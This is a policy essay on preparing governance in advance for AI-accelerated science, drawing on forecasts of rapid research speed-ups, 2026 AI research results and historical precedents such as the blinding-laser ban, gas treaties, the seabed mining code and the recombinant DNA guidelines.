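# Preparing governance before AI-accelerated science arrives

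## Why rules might have to be written before the hazard exists

Most laws on dangerous technologies come after the technology. A new chemical or weapon enters use, people find out what it does, and a legislature or treaty conference spends some years agreeing on limits. That works well enough if the technology changes little in the meantime. The alternative is to do part of the work early, by drafting rules, training assessors and negotiating agreements before anyone has built the technology. An advance rule is one that a government adopts before the technology or use it addresses exists or has spread.

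Interest in writing rules before a hazard exists has grown because of AI-accelerated science, meaning research in which AI systems do enough of the work to make discovery much faster than it was. The worry is that such research might create, or bring about sooner, engineered pathogens, toxic agents, ways of breaking encryption, new weapons, and risky activities in space or the environment. How AI systems themselves behave is a separate problem.

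### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They first imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, in the decade after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test would follow about 200 days later. Astronauts would reach the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes of that time to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had only a day to decide, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

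Laboratories working ten times faster would not make people think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions keep fixed calendars, so the speed-up would do more than make the same events happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which the century keeps its length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A real example, on a small scale, is the US Food and Drug Administration's key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine in 2020. The agency held it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice.

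The argument for expecting a speed-up of this size starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold and the computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers that companies could run grows about 25-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

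More effort does not yield proportionally more progress, and the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow from growth economics allows for this:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because the easy ideas are found first. With effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is the ordinary pace. To make that ten times faster immediately, effort must rise about 21.5-fold. To keep it there as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 40% a year for ten years, or about another 29-fold. Achieving a century of progress in a decade therefore takes roughly 600 times today's research effort.

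Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that threshold. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own development. AI research effort still rises about ten-million-fold over the following decade, enough by this formula for more than 300 years of progress.

The argument is weakest where research involves waiting, because cells have to grow and patients have to be followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones far better, and they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to be safe. That still leaves a wide margin. But one of their footnotes considers the possibility that extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten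 million-fold increase in effort would then give technology growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up from their 1.5% baseline. That is before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that on these assumptions the case no longer seems clear. Data on human researchers cannot really settle how progress would scale with effort, because nobody has ever added researchers on this scale.

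The forecast is also conditional. The decade it describes begins soon after AI matches human research effort, whenever that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it fairly likely that AI will reach that point within years, but they do not claim to know.

### The pace in 2026

They expected the acceleration to be uneven, and strongest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation. So far that looks right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about one in eleven.

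One famous problem illustrates the change better. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Over decades, people had lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reaches 9/4 (2.25), and in November it published a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

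Cryptography matters more for governance because a piece of mathematics can itself be a hazard there. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had come through two years of expert review, but an AI model working with one researcher took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to halve its effective key strength. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, which caused no disruption because nobody had deployed it. But the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 concern cryptography already in use.

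None of these results needed a wet laboratory. In biology, chemistry and weapons, a discovery may take much longer to become a hazard because the work requires laboratories, factories and trials.

There is also direct evidence against a general take-off, at least up to the autumn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses how far AI is automating AI research at Google DeepMind. It reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is taking over some components of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

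But in an interview on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI may be doing a large share of the work while the work gets harder, so that the overall rate barely changes. The October assessment is the better guide to the rate because it looks at the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about causes.

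Google's finding counts against the century-in-a-decade argument less than it first seems to, because the conservative scenario already assumes that AI does not accelerate its own development. The finding does suggest that AI has yet to replace human researchers even in AI research, where one would expect it to happen early, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade has probably not begun. Mathematics has sped up enormously in a year. A tenfold speed-up across science is still a forecast, but one serious enough to plan for.

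### Lead time

Lead time is the time from noticing a hazard to having a response in force. Suppose a law takes effect four years after the first warning. At today's pace of research, the technology will have advanced by four years in the meantime. If research runs ten times faster, the same four years will bring as much change as forty years would at today's pace.

Four years is a reasonable assumption. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. At ten times the current pace, three years would produce thirty years' worth of research.

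Legislating faster is only a partial solution. If science moved ten times faster, the whole legislative process would have to fit into about five months to limit the gap to four years' worth of change at the old pace. Starting earlier is also difficult, because a government that wants four calendar years of warning has to recognise the hazard when it is still forty years away at the old pace. For the atomic bomb, that would have meant starting in 1905, thirty-three years before anyone discovered fission.

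The remaining option is to do the slow parts beforehand. Much of the four years is spent on questions that depend only loosely on the technology, such as which agency is in charge, what it may order, who pays, and how states check on one another. Some of the other work can be handled through contingent regulation, a rule adopted now that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. If this preparation cut the four years to six months, the tenfold pace would still bring five years' worth of change in that time, which is uncomfortable but workable for a regulator. Not everything needs to be done now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think some decisions can wait for better AI advice.

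### Anticipatory governance

This sort of preparation is known as anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to steer a technology while its effects are still uncertain. The usual reference is *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014), which developed the idea around the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. Guston describes a capacity, spread widely through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three parts are foresight (thinking through plausible futures), engagement (drawing the public into the discussion) and integration (bringing questions about consequences into the research itself).

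The word "anticipatory" misleads people because anticipation is different from prediction, a distinction Nerlich (2014) discusses in *Anticipation and prediction*. A fire service keeps engines ready without forecasting which house will burn. If the idea is sound, a government could likewise prepare for AI-accelerated science without knowing which technology will arrive first, though it is harder to say whether it could prepare in enough detail to be useful.

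Governments have a more practical template from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mainly of wealthy countries. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, from 2024, has five elements:

1. building values into the innovation process;
2. strengthening foresight and technology assessment, which is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform public decisions;
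3. engaging stakeholders and society;
4. making regulation agile and adaptive;
5. reinforcing international cooperation in science and in setting norms.

The OECD intends the five elements to work together and has begun applying them. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* presents a toolkit for neurotechnology built on the elements, with possible actions under 13 goals. Bergeson and Hutton reported that in May 2026 the OECD used the framework to review national policies on synthetic biology. Both fields already exist, which limits what these exercises can teach about unknown technologies. The OECD also holds that values must be debated in the context of particular technologies, which suggests that some of the work cannot start until people know roughly what they are dealing with.

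### The case against early rules

The main objection to early rules is that they rest on poor information and may block good uses. People writing a rule before a technology exists do not know which version will be dangerous, who will want it or what it will cure. They may ban a technique that turns out to be the basis of a vaccine, or guard against a hazard that never appears while missing one from a field they had not considered.

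Even the Centre for Future Generations, which wants governments to move quickly, warns that the EU's efforts on AI "risk being premature" and could lock institutions into a path that does not fit how AI develops. It expects the AI Act to be difficult to amend. If a mistaken ban takes four years to repeal while research runs at ten times its old pace, the ban delays useful work that would once have taken forty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same acceleration to bring large medical advances, so a bad rule could do great harm.

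Aykut et al. argue in an editorial for *Science & Technology Studies* that producing knowledge about the future makes it less open and risks closing off possibilities that people might otherwise have pursued. A list of hazards drawn up by experts today would direct money and attention for years, whether or not it was a good list. Guston's critics had already complained that nanotechnology was too poorly defined to govern in advance, and the category of things AI helps to discover is much less defined than nanotechnology.

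The objection is strong against a detailed ban on a technique nobody has seen, but fairly weak against hiring people who can tell a dangerous result from a harmless one. Most proposals fall somewhere in between, and each later step requires asking what the rule assumes about the technology and what happens if that assumption is wrong.

Preparation naturally starts with the record of past rules written in advance. A government then has to choose what to prepare for, identify measures worth taking whatever happens, and set up a body able to assess what appears. Next, it has to word the rules, decide what will bring them into force, and choose between broad emergency powers and detailed rules. Governments also have to negotiate what they will do jointly. The last steps are to set review and expiry dates, then test the whole arrangement before anyone needs it.

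## What happened when rules were written in advance

Weapons law has the longest record of advance rules, because governments have often foreseen a new weapon and not wanted to face it. Later examples come from space, seabed mining and biology. Some of the rules held for decades, some failed within weeks of their first real test, and a few held mainly because nobody wanted to break them.

### Explosive bullets and bombs from balloons

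In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition stores, which exploded when it hit something hard. An 1867 version also exploded on soft targets, so it could burst inside a person. Russia offered to give the bullet up if other powers did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. They reasoned that an army needs only to weaken the enemy's forces and gains nothing by making wounds worse.

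The parties promised to give up these projectiles only "in case of war among themselves", according to the operative clause quoted by Finabel (2026), a study centre for Europe's land forces. Britain had pressed for that limit, which left its troops free to use explosive bullets in colonial wars.

Ammunition then changed in ways the drafters had not foreseen. In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding. The British government correctly argued that the 1868 declaration did not cover it. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 banned it anyway, partly because its wounds were so similar to those from exploding bullets and partly, British commentators suspected, to deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain accepted the ban in 1907. Tracer rounds and small explosive shells for use against equipment also became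 standard, although many weigh less than 400 grams. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude that states have not kept to the letter of the 1868 declaration but have kept to its spirit, since armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside people.

The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Delegates worried that balloons would drift over the lines and bomb undefended towns indiscriminately. They set an expiry date because they expected somebody would soon build a steerable airship that could drop bombs more accurately.

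That forecast was right, and the ban failed as a result. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted the restriction. Britain, which had refused to ratify the ban in 1899, now wanted to extend it because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. The conference formally renewed the ban, which is why Scharre and Lamberth count it as reaffirmed, but too few major powers joined for it to matter. Delegates also agreed a permanent rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in 1911, and early in the First World War a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

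### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, and a laser strong enough for those tasks could also blind a soldier. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few interested states objected. Most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

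The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to gather evidence on whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons, what they did to the eye, how sudden blindness compared with other battle injuries, and whether existing law already forbade them. The comparison with other injuries mattered because opponents argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Even so, most governments stayed indifferent.

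Public anger about landmines led France to request a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states can extend by adding protocols. Sweden persuaded the organisers to leave room for a new protocol, which created an opening to negotiate limits on blinding weapons. The ICRC wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. Several governments would accept only a ban on a type of weapon, and many insisted on keeping range-finders legal. In January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol on blinding weapons.

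In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its major applications. An American rifle-mounted system that could blind people permanently from a kilometre away was due to be manufactured the same year. Doswald-Beck writes that ministries that had thought the problem was far off stopped being indifferent once these products appeared. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July, and the Pentagon came out in favour of a ban on September 1. States adopted the protocol on October 13.

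The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held well. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found that no state had ever used such a weapon in armed conflict, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 ratifications by July 2024. But the ban is narrow. It covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", a qualification that VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* highlights, and it permits lasers that dazzle temporarily or blind by accident. A critic in Just Security objected that treatments for blindness are improving, so the ban might come to depend on an outdated belief that the injury is permanent.

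Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best time to secure control of a weapon is when a battle-ready version seems imminent. Lasers fit this pattern, since a proposal to control them failed in 1986 and a similar one succeeded in 1995, about half a year after the arms fair. Negotiators could move that fast because nine years of work had already given them medical evidence, draft wording and a treaty to attach it to. If research ran ten times faster, the period in which a weapon was imminent but not yet in service might last only weeks, and a government that had done none of this work would probably miss it.

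### Gas and bombing in two world wars

Scholars who defend early regulation argue from the cases of bullets, balloons and lasers that a ban is most likely to succeed when states expect little military value from a weapon and have strong moral objections to it. They also argue that a rule that fails at first can still be useful, because later negotiators reuse its language and a weapon that has been regulated rarely becomes completely unregulated again. High expected value sometimes helps a ban, they add, if the value would go to a rival, as with Britain's change of mind about air power.

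The bombing of cities is a hard test of both lessons. The first fits 1907 well, when support for a ban collapsed as aircraft became more promising. It also explains why governments kept investing afterwards. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing would cause a complete breakdown of social order and force a quick surrender. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect on morale was twenty times the material damage. Both were badly wrong, but states act on the value they expect a weapon to have, and nobody could correct these estimates until a war had tested them.

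Expected value explains less about what happened once the Second World War began. In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the 1907 rule did not protect the city because it had defences. Hitler initially ordered attacks only on military targets in Britain, which could retaliate. On August 24, 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon abandoned restraint. The Royal Air Force estimated that the bombing destroyed at least 40% of each of more than twenty German cities.

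Yet the same governments, each with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in store, made almost no use of gas on the battlefield. (Germany did use gas to murder civilians in the Holocaust, and Japan used small amounts against China, which could not retaliate with gas.) This restraint is remarkable because the first rule on gas, the 1899 conference's ban on projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, had failed completely. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that the ban did not apply because canisters were not projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells too, about 66 million by the end of the war. In 1925 states signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas however an army delivered it.

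Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of the difference to experience. In 1915 commanders had hoped gas might break the stalemate, but by 1939 they knew that it would not win battles and that the enemy would reply with more of it. But they also see no evidence that British or German leaders expected bombing to bring a quick surrender, so military value cannot fully explain the difference. The rest came from how clear the rules were. An army either uses gas or does not, and the enemy can tell. A rule that allows bombs on a factory but not on the houses next to it is open to dispute, and a navigation error is enough to breach it. Leaders could also keep gas in depots, whereas their bombers flew every night.

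The template argument is weaker for aerial bombing. Lawyers built on the early air rules in a 1923 draft code that no state adopted and a 1938 League of Nations resolution, and states finally agreed detailed rules on attacks from the air in 1977. That was 78 years after the balloon ban, and bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the meantime. Nobody can say whether the 1977 rules owed more to the 1899 ban or to the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. Almost any law has some precedent, so the argument is hard to refute. It is more convincing for bullets and gas, where the later rules closely resembled the earlier ones and came after 31 and 26 years respectively.

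### Space and the seabed

States signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. Its drafters foresaw nuclear weapons in orbit and a scramble for territory, and they banned both, along with military bases on the Moon. Scharre and Lamberth think the weapons provisions lasted because weapons there had little military value, the ban was clear, and only a few states could have broken it. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that travelled part of the way round the Earth before coming down. The United States decided that this did not breach the treaty, since the missile never completed an orbit. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

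The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty did not foresee how crowded orbit would become. Zannoni (2022) notes in *Out of sight, out of mind?* that they wrote only general provisions on the space environment, which lawyers widely consider inadequate for the amount of debris now in orbit. Article IX requires states to consult before any activity that may harmfully interfere with others. An article in War on the Rocks points out that this only works if people have time to talk. Automated systems now change a satellite's course in a split second to avoid a collision.

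The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the Cold War institutions for space no longer do the job states created them for. But the 1967 treaty is difficult to correct. States have never used its amendment procedure, and Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers formal amendment politically unrealistic. Sandler proposes a regular conference of the parties, which many other treaties have.

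The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to go further by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international regime for mining them when exploitation was "about to become feasible". Deferring the details was sensible, but the principle already implied that a country able to mine would have to share the proceeds. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the agreement has fewer than twenty parties. In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens rights over resources they extract in space. Raising the question early mainly showed which states would refuse such terms.

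Seabed mining followed a similar path but ended better. In the 1960s many people expected companies to start collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor within a couple of decades. Negotiators wrote a full mining code into the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. It created an international authority to issue licences and run its own mining enterprise. It also capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and could oblige companies to sell their technology to the enterprise. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, largely because of these provisions. After the convention was written, metal prices fell and the industry did not develop.

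The convention provided for a review of the mining system, but only fifteen years after commercial production began, and production had not begun. States instead negotiated a separate agreement in 1994, which overrides the convention where the two conflict. It dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sales, and most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not ratified the convention. So the original rules failed and were revised before any commercial mine existed. States could revise them because no mining company yet had profits to defend under the old terms, and because the states that had already ratified wanted the others to join.

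### Recombinant DNA and human embryos

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a gut bacterium, and colleagues asked what would happen if it escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They recommended resuming most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

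The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins. They applied only to institutions that took NIH money, although many companies followed them voluntarily.

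The hazard turned out to be smaller than people had feared. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no prior approval. In at least one notable breach, a San Francisco team racing to clone an insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA in 1977 before NIH had certified it. The public learned of this only months later.

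The rules delayed some research, and one can read the episode as either a success or a false alarm. But most scientists complied, even though the rules covered a technique they badly wanted to use, and the agency could revise the text when evidence arrived without asking a legislature or 100 governments. Asilomar's organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, which made agreement easier but limits how much can be learned from the episode about either subject.

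The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory was set further ahead of the technology needed to reach it. An American advisory board proposed it in 1979, the year after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it too, and Britain made it law in 1990. Around day 14 the embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a body axis, after which it can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

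For decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the lab for 14 days, so the 14-day rule did not restrict research. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change the rule followed quickly. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit the next year. Supporters of the change hope to learn why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks. Opponents reply that a limit is pointless if governments extend it as soon as scientists can reach it.

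Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, so a count of days from fertilisation does not straightforwardly apply to them.

### Rules that expire and rules that come too soon

Crootof calls treaties that technology has made outdated *jurisprudential space junk*, which is also the title of a chapter. Like dead satellites, they stay in place after they have stopped working. The 400-gram limit is one example, and the 1899 rule on gas shells became another once canisters were available.

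Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that new technology doesn't inevitably make rules obsolete. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is about 350 words long, and over five decades governments read its general language to cover several new chemical weapons technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much more precise and takes up over 200 pages. When novichok nerve agents came to light, its members had to amend it formally, which required the cooperation of the state that had invented them. The comparison suggests that some obsolescence comes from how rules are drafted, though the shorter treaty also lacks the inspections that make the longer one enforceable.

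The opposite mistake is to regulate something that never arrives. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, calls this jumping the gun and cites a 1950s debate about a treaty for the centre of the Earth. That debate did no harm. The mining code of 1982 did more harm, because objections to it kept major states out of a convention that also covered fishing, navigation and pollution, and the convention did not enter into force until 1994.

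Waiting is also risky because, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, a technology has become entrenched by the time people know enough to control it well. The balloon ban illustrates how quickly this can happen. States could agree on a restriction in 1899 because they did not know what aircraft would do. Eight years later, several of them refused because they had learned more.

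### The selection problem

Human Rights Watch has presented the laser ban as a model for banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its *Precedent for Preemption* concedes that lasers would not have transformed warfare and autonomous weapons might, but argues that this makes an early ban more urgent. Crootof replies that this difference makes such a ban less likely. She and another scholar, Sean Watts, draw on the history of weapons bans to identify twelve features that favour success, including that the weapon is ineffective and that other means exist to achieve the same end. Lasers had most of these features. For example, an army that gave up permanent blinding could still dazzle or shoot its enemies. Crootof finds that autonomous weapons clearly have only one of the features, the engagement of campaigners.

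Crootof has the better argument on this point. Urgency gives campaigners a reason to want a ban but does little to persuade the states that would have to give something up.

The record of past bans is a poor guide to whether bans work, because states agree most readily to ban things they do not want, and those bans hold because nobody wanted the things. Suppose governments consider twenty new weapons, ten of them useless and ten valuable. They ban eight of the useless ones and two of the valuable ones. The bans on the useless weapons hold, and the other two collapse in the next war. A historian would count eight successes in ten, although those eight bans had not changed what anyone did.

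The bias can also make advance rules look less effective than they are. If a government never starts a weapons programme because of a rule, there is little evidence of that success, while a broken rule leaves ruins and court cases. Counting successes and failures cannot settle how well advance rules work unless we know what states would have done without them.

Cases where people had something to gain by breaking a rule are more informative. The researchers racing to clone insulin had such an incentive, and most of them complied. The embryo teams had one from 2016, and they stopped in time. Generals in the Second World War had a modest reason to use gas, since even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, but they also strongly feared retaliation. The industrial countries had a great deal to gain from escaping the seabed code, and they stayed out until others changed it. These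 cases suggest that a rule can restrain people who want the technology if somebody can punish them or withdraw their funding, or if the rule still lets most of the work go ahead.

### Four conditions

Four conditions account for much of the difference between the cases. The parties bound by the rule should lose little by obeying it. The rule should name an act that people can recognise, such as using gas, because people can argue over a matter of degree. Others should be able to see a breach. Finally, the rule should be practical to amend when the technology changes, whereas the Outer Space Treaty can be amended only in theory.

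Governments have little control over how valuable a discovery is, and one that promises cures or profits as well as harm will often be valuable. The recombinant DNA guidelines are the most encouraging precedent for such discoveries, because they covered valuable research and relied on being easy to revise. But they were national rules backed by research grants, and no international body has comparable leverage over states.

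| Case | Low value to those bound | Nameable act | Visible breaches | A way to amend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, from wounds | Only by new treaty | Purpose held, weight limit did not |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | At first | Yes | Yes | Only by renewal | Lapsed as aircraft improved |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown until used | Yes, but too narrow | Yes | Only by new treaty | Failed in 1915, replaced in 1925 |
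| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Partly, since design intent matters | Yes | Held |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Partly | On paper | Held so far |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | No | No, details deferred | Yes | Yes, but main powers absent | Little effect |
| Seabed mining code, 1982 | No | Yes | Yes | Review tied to production | Rewritten in 1994 |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, by the agency | Mostly obeyed, then relaxed |
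| 14-day embryo limit, 1990 in Britain | Until 2016 | Yes | Partly, through licensing | Yes, by legislation | Held, now under pressure |

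## Choosing what to prepare for when the order of technologies is unknown

The diplomats who banned blinding lasers knew which technology they were regulating. A government preparing for AI-accelerated science can only list technologies that research might produce. Some will never appear, the others may arrive in any order, and the worst hazard may not be on the list. A sceptic could say that nobody can decide what to prepare from such a list. Whether that is right depends on how inaccurate technology forecasts are and how much the preparation relies on them.

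### How well people have forecast technology

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, if we don't just pick those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes an attempt by Arb Research to find out. Arb gathered about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and scored the predictions about technology. All three were famous for their novels, so nobody had selected them for accuracy. The figures below cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

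| Author | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, technical capabilities only | Share right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Together they got 171 of 389 right, or 44%. The scorers left out another 69 predictions as ambiguous or near misses, and counting those as wrong would lower the figure to 37%. A prediction counted as difficult if it went beyond the trend of its day or was unusually detailed. In 1964, for instance, Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

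Professional forecasters did about as well. A 2002 review of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, judged about 45% of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting track records for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95% confident. Two other reviews found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists much more harshly. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

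These numbers are hard to compare, because forecasters can raise their scores by predicting obvious things and some reviewers are stricter than others. Karnofsky considers the record fine on the whole. It seems fair to conclude that thoughtful people making non-obvious predictions are often right a bit under half the time and have tended to be much too confident.

Horizon scans, in which a panel of experts picks out developments worth watching, are harder to score. The panel may have been right to watch a topic even if it comes to nothing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), one such scan, draws on 192 scientists and technologists to assess where science is most likely to affect the United Nations' work.

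A hit rate also leaves out the inventions that nobody predicted, which is probably the bigger problem for governance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most future developments might be ones nobody has yet imagined. They add that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century's main challenges would not have come close to predicting many of them.

### Wrong about what, or wrong about when

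Some failed predictions are right about the technology but wrong about the date. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" within a period that ended in 1983. Arb scored that as wrong, though several robots have since driven around the planet. Clarke also imagined that, perhaps before 2000, huge fusion-powered factories would extract metals from seawater. No such factory exists, and there may never be one.

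The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions show how quickly accuracy can fall as forecasts reach further ahead. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false. Of those for 2019, 52% were false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil too aggressive overall, but suspects that some of these predictions will look early rather than wrong if AI turns out to be as important as Kurzweil expected. Arb's data provides little evidence about timing because most of the predictions in it had no clear date, so the scorers filled in the author's average.

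Misjudging whether a technology is possible has different consequences from misjudging when it will arrive. A government that prepares for something impossible wastes the whole effort. One that prepares twenty years early mostly pays for upkeep, although its rules may become outdated before they are needed. One that prepares a few years late may get no benefit.

AI makes predicted dates even less reliable, and it can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that at today's pace one technology is 15 years away and another is 25. The first depends on laboratory trials, which AI makes three times faster, so it now takes five years. The second depends mostly on calculation, which AI makes ten times faster, so it takes two and a half. A government that prepared for them in the original order would start with the wrong one, even if the forecast was correct for research at today's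 pace.

So the sceptic is largely right about order and timing, but only partly right about substance. Preparation has to be based on what will still be true if the predicted dates are wrong.

### A named technology, a class of harm, or anything at all

A rule about a named technology can specify the forbidden act and the laboratories and suppliers it affects, and officials know which scientific results to watch for. But the rule is useless if the technology never arrives, and it may not cover a different technology with the same effect, as happened when Germany released gas from canisters in 1915. If lists of hazards are about as accurate as the forecasts above, a government that prepares for ten named hazards should expect five or six preparations to go unused. That would be acceptable for a few pages of draft rules but not for ten new agencies.

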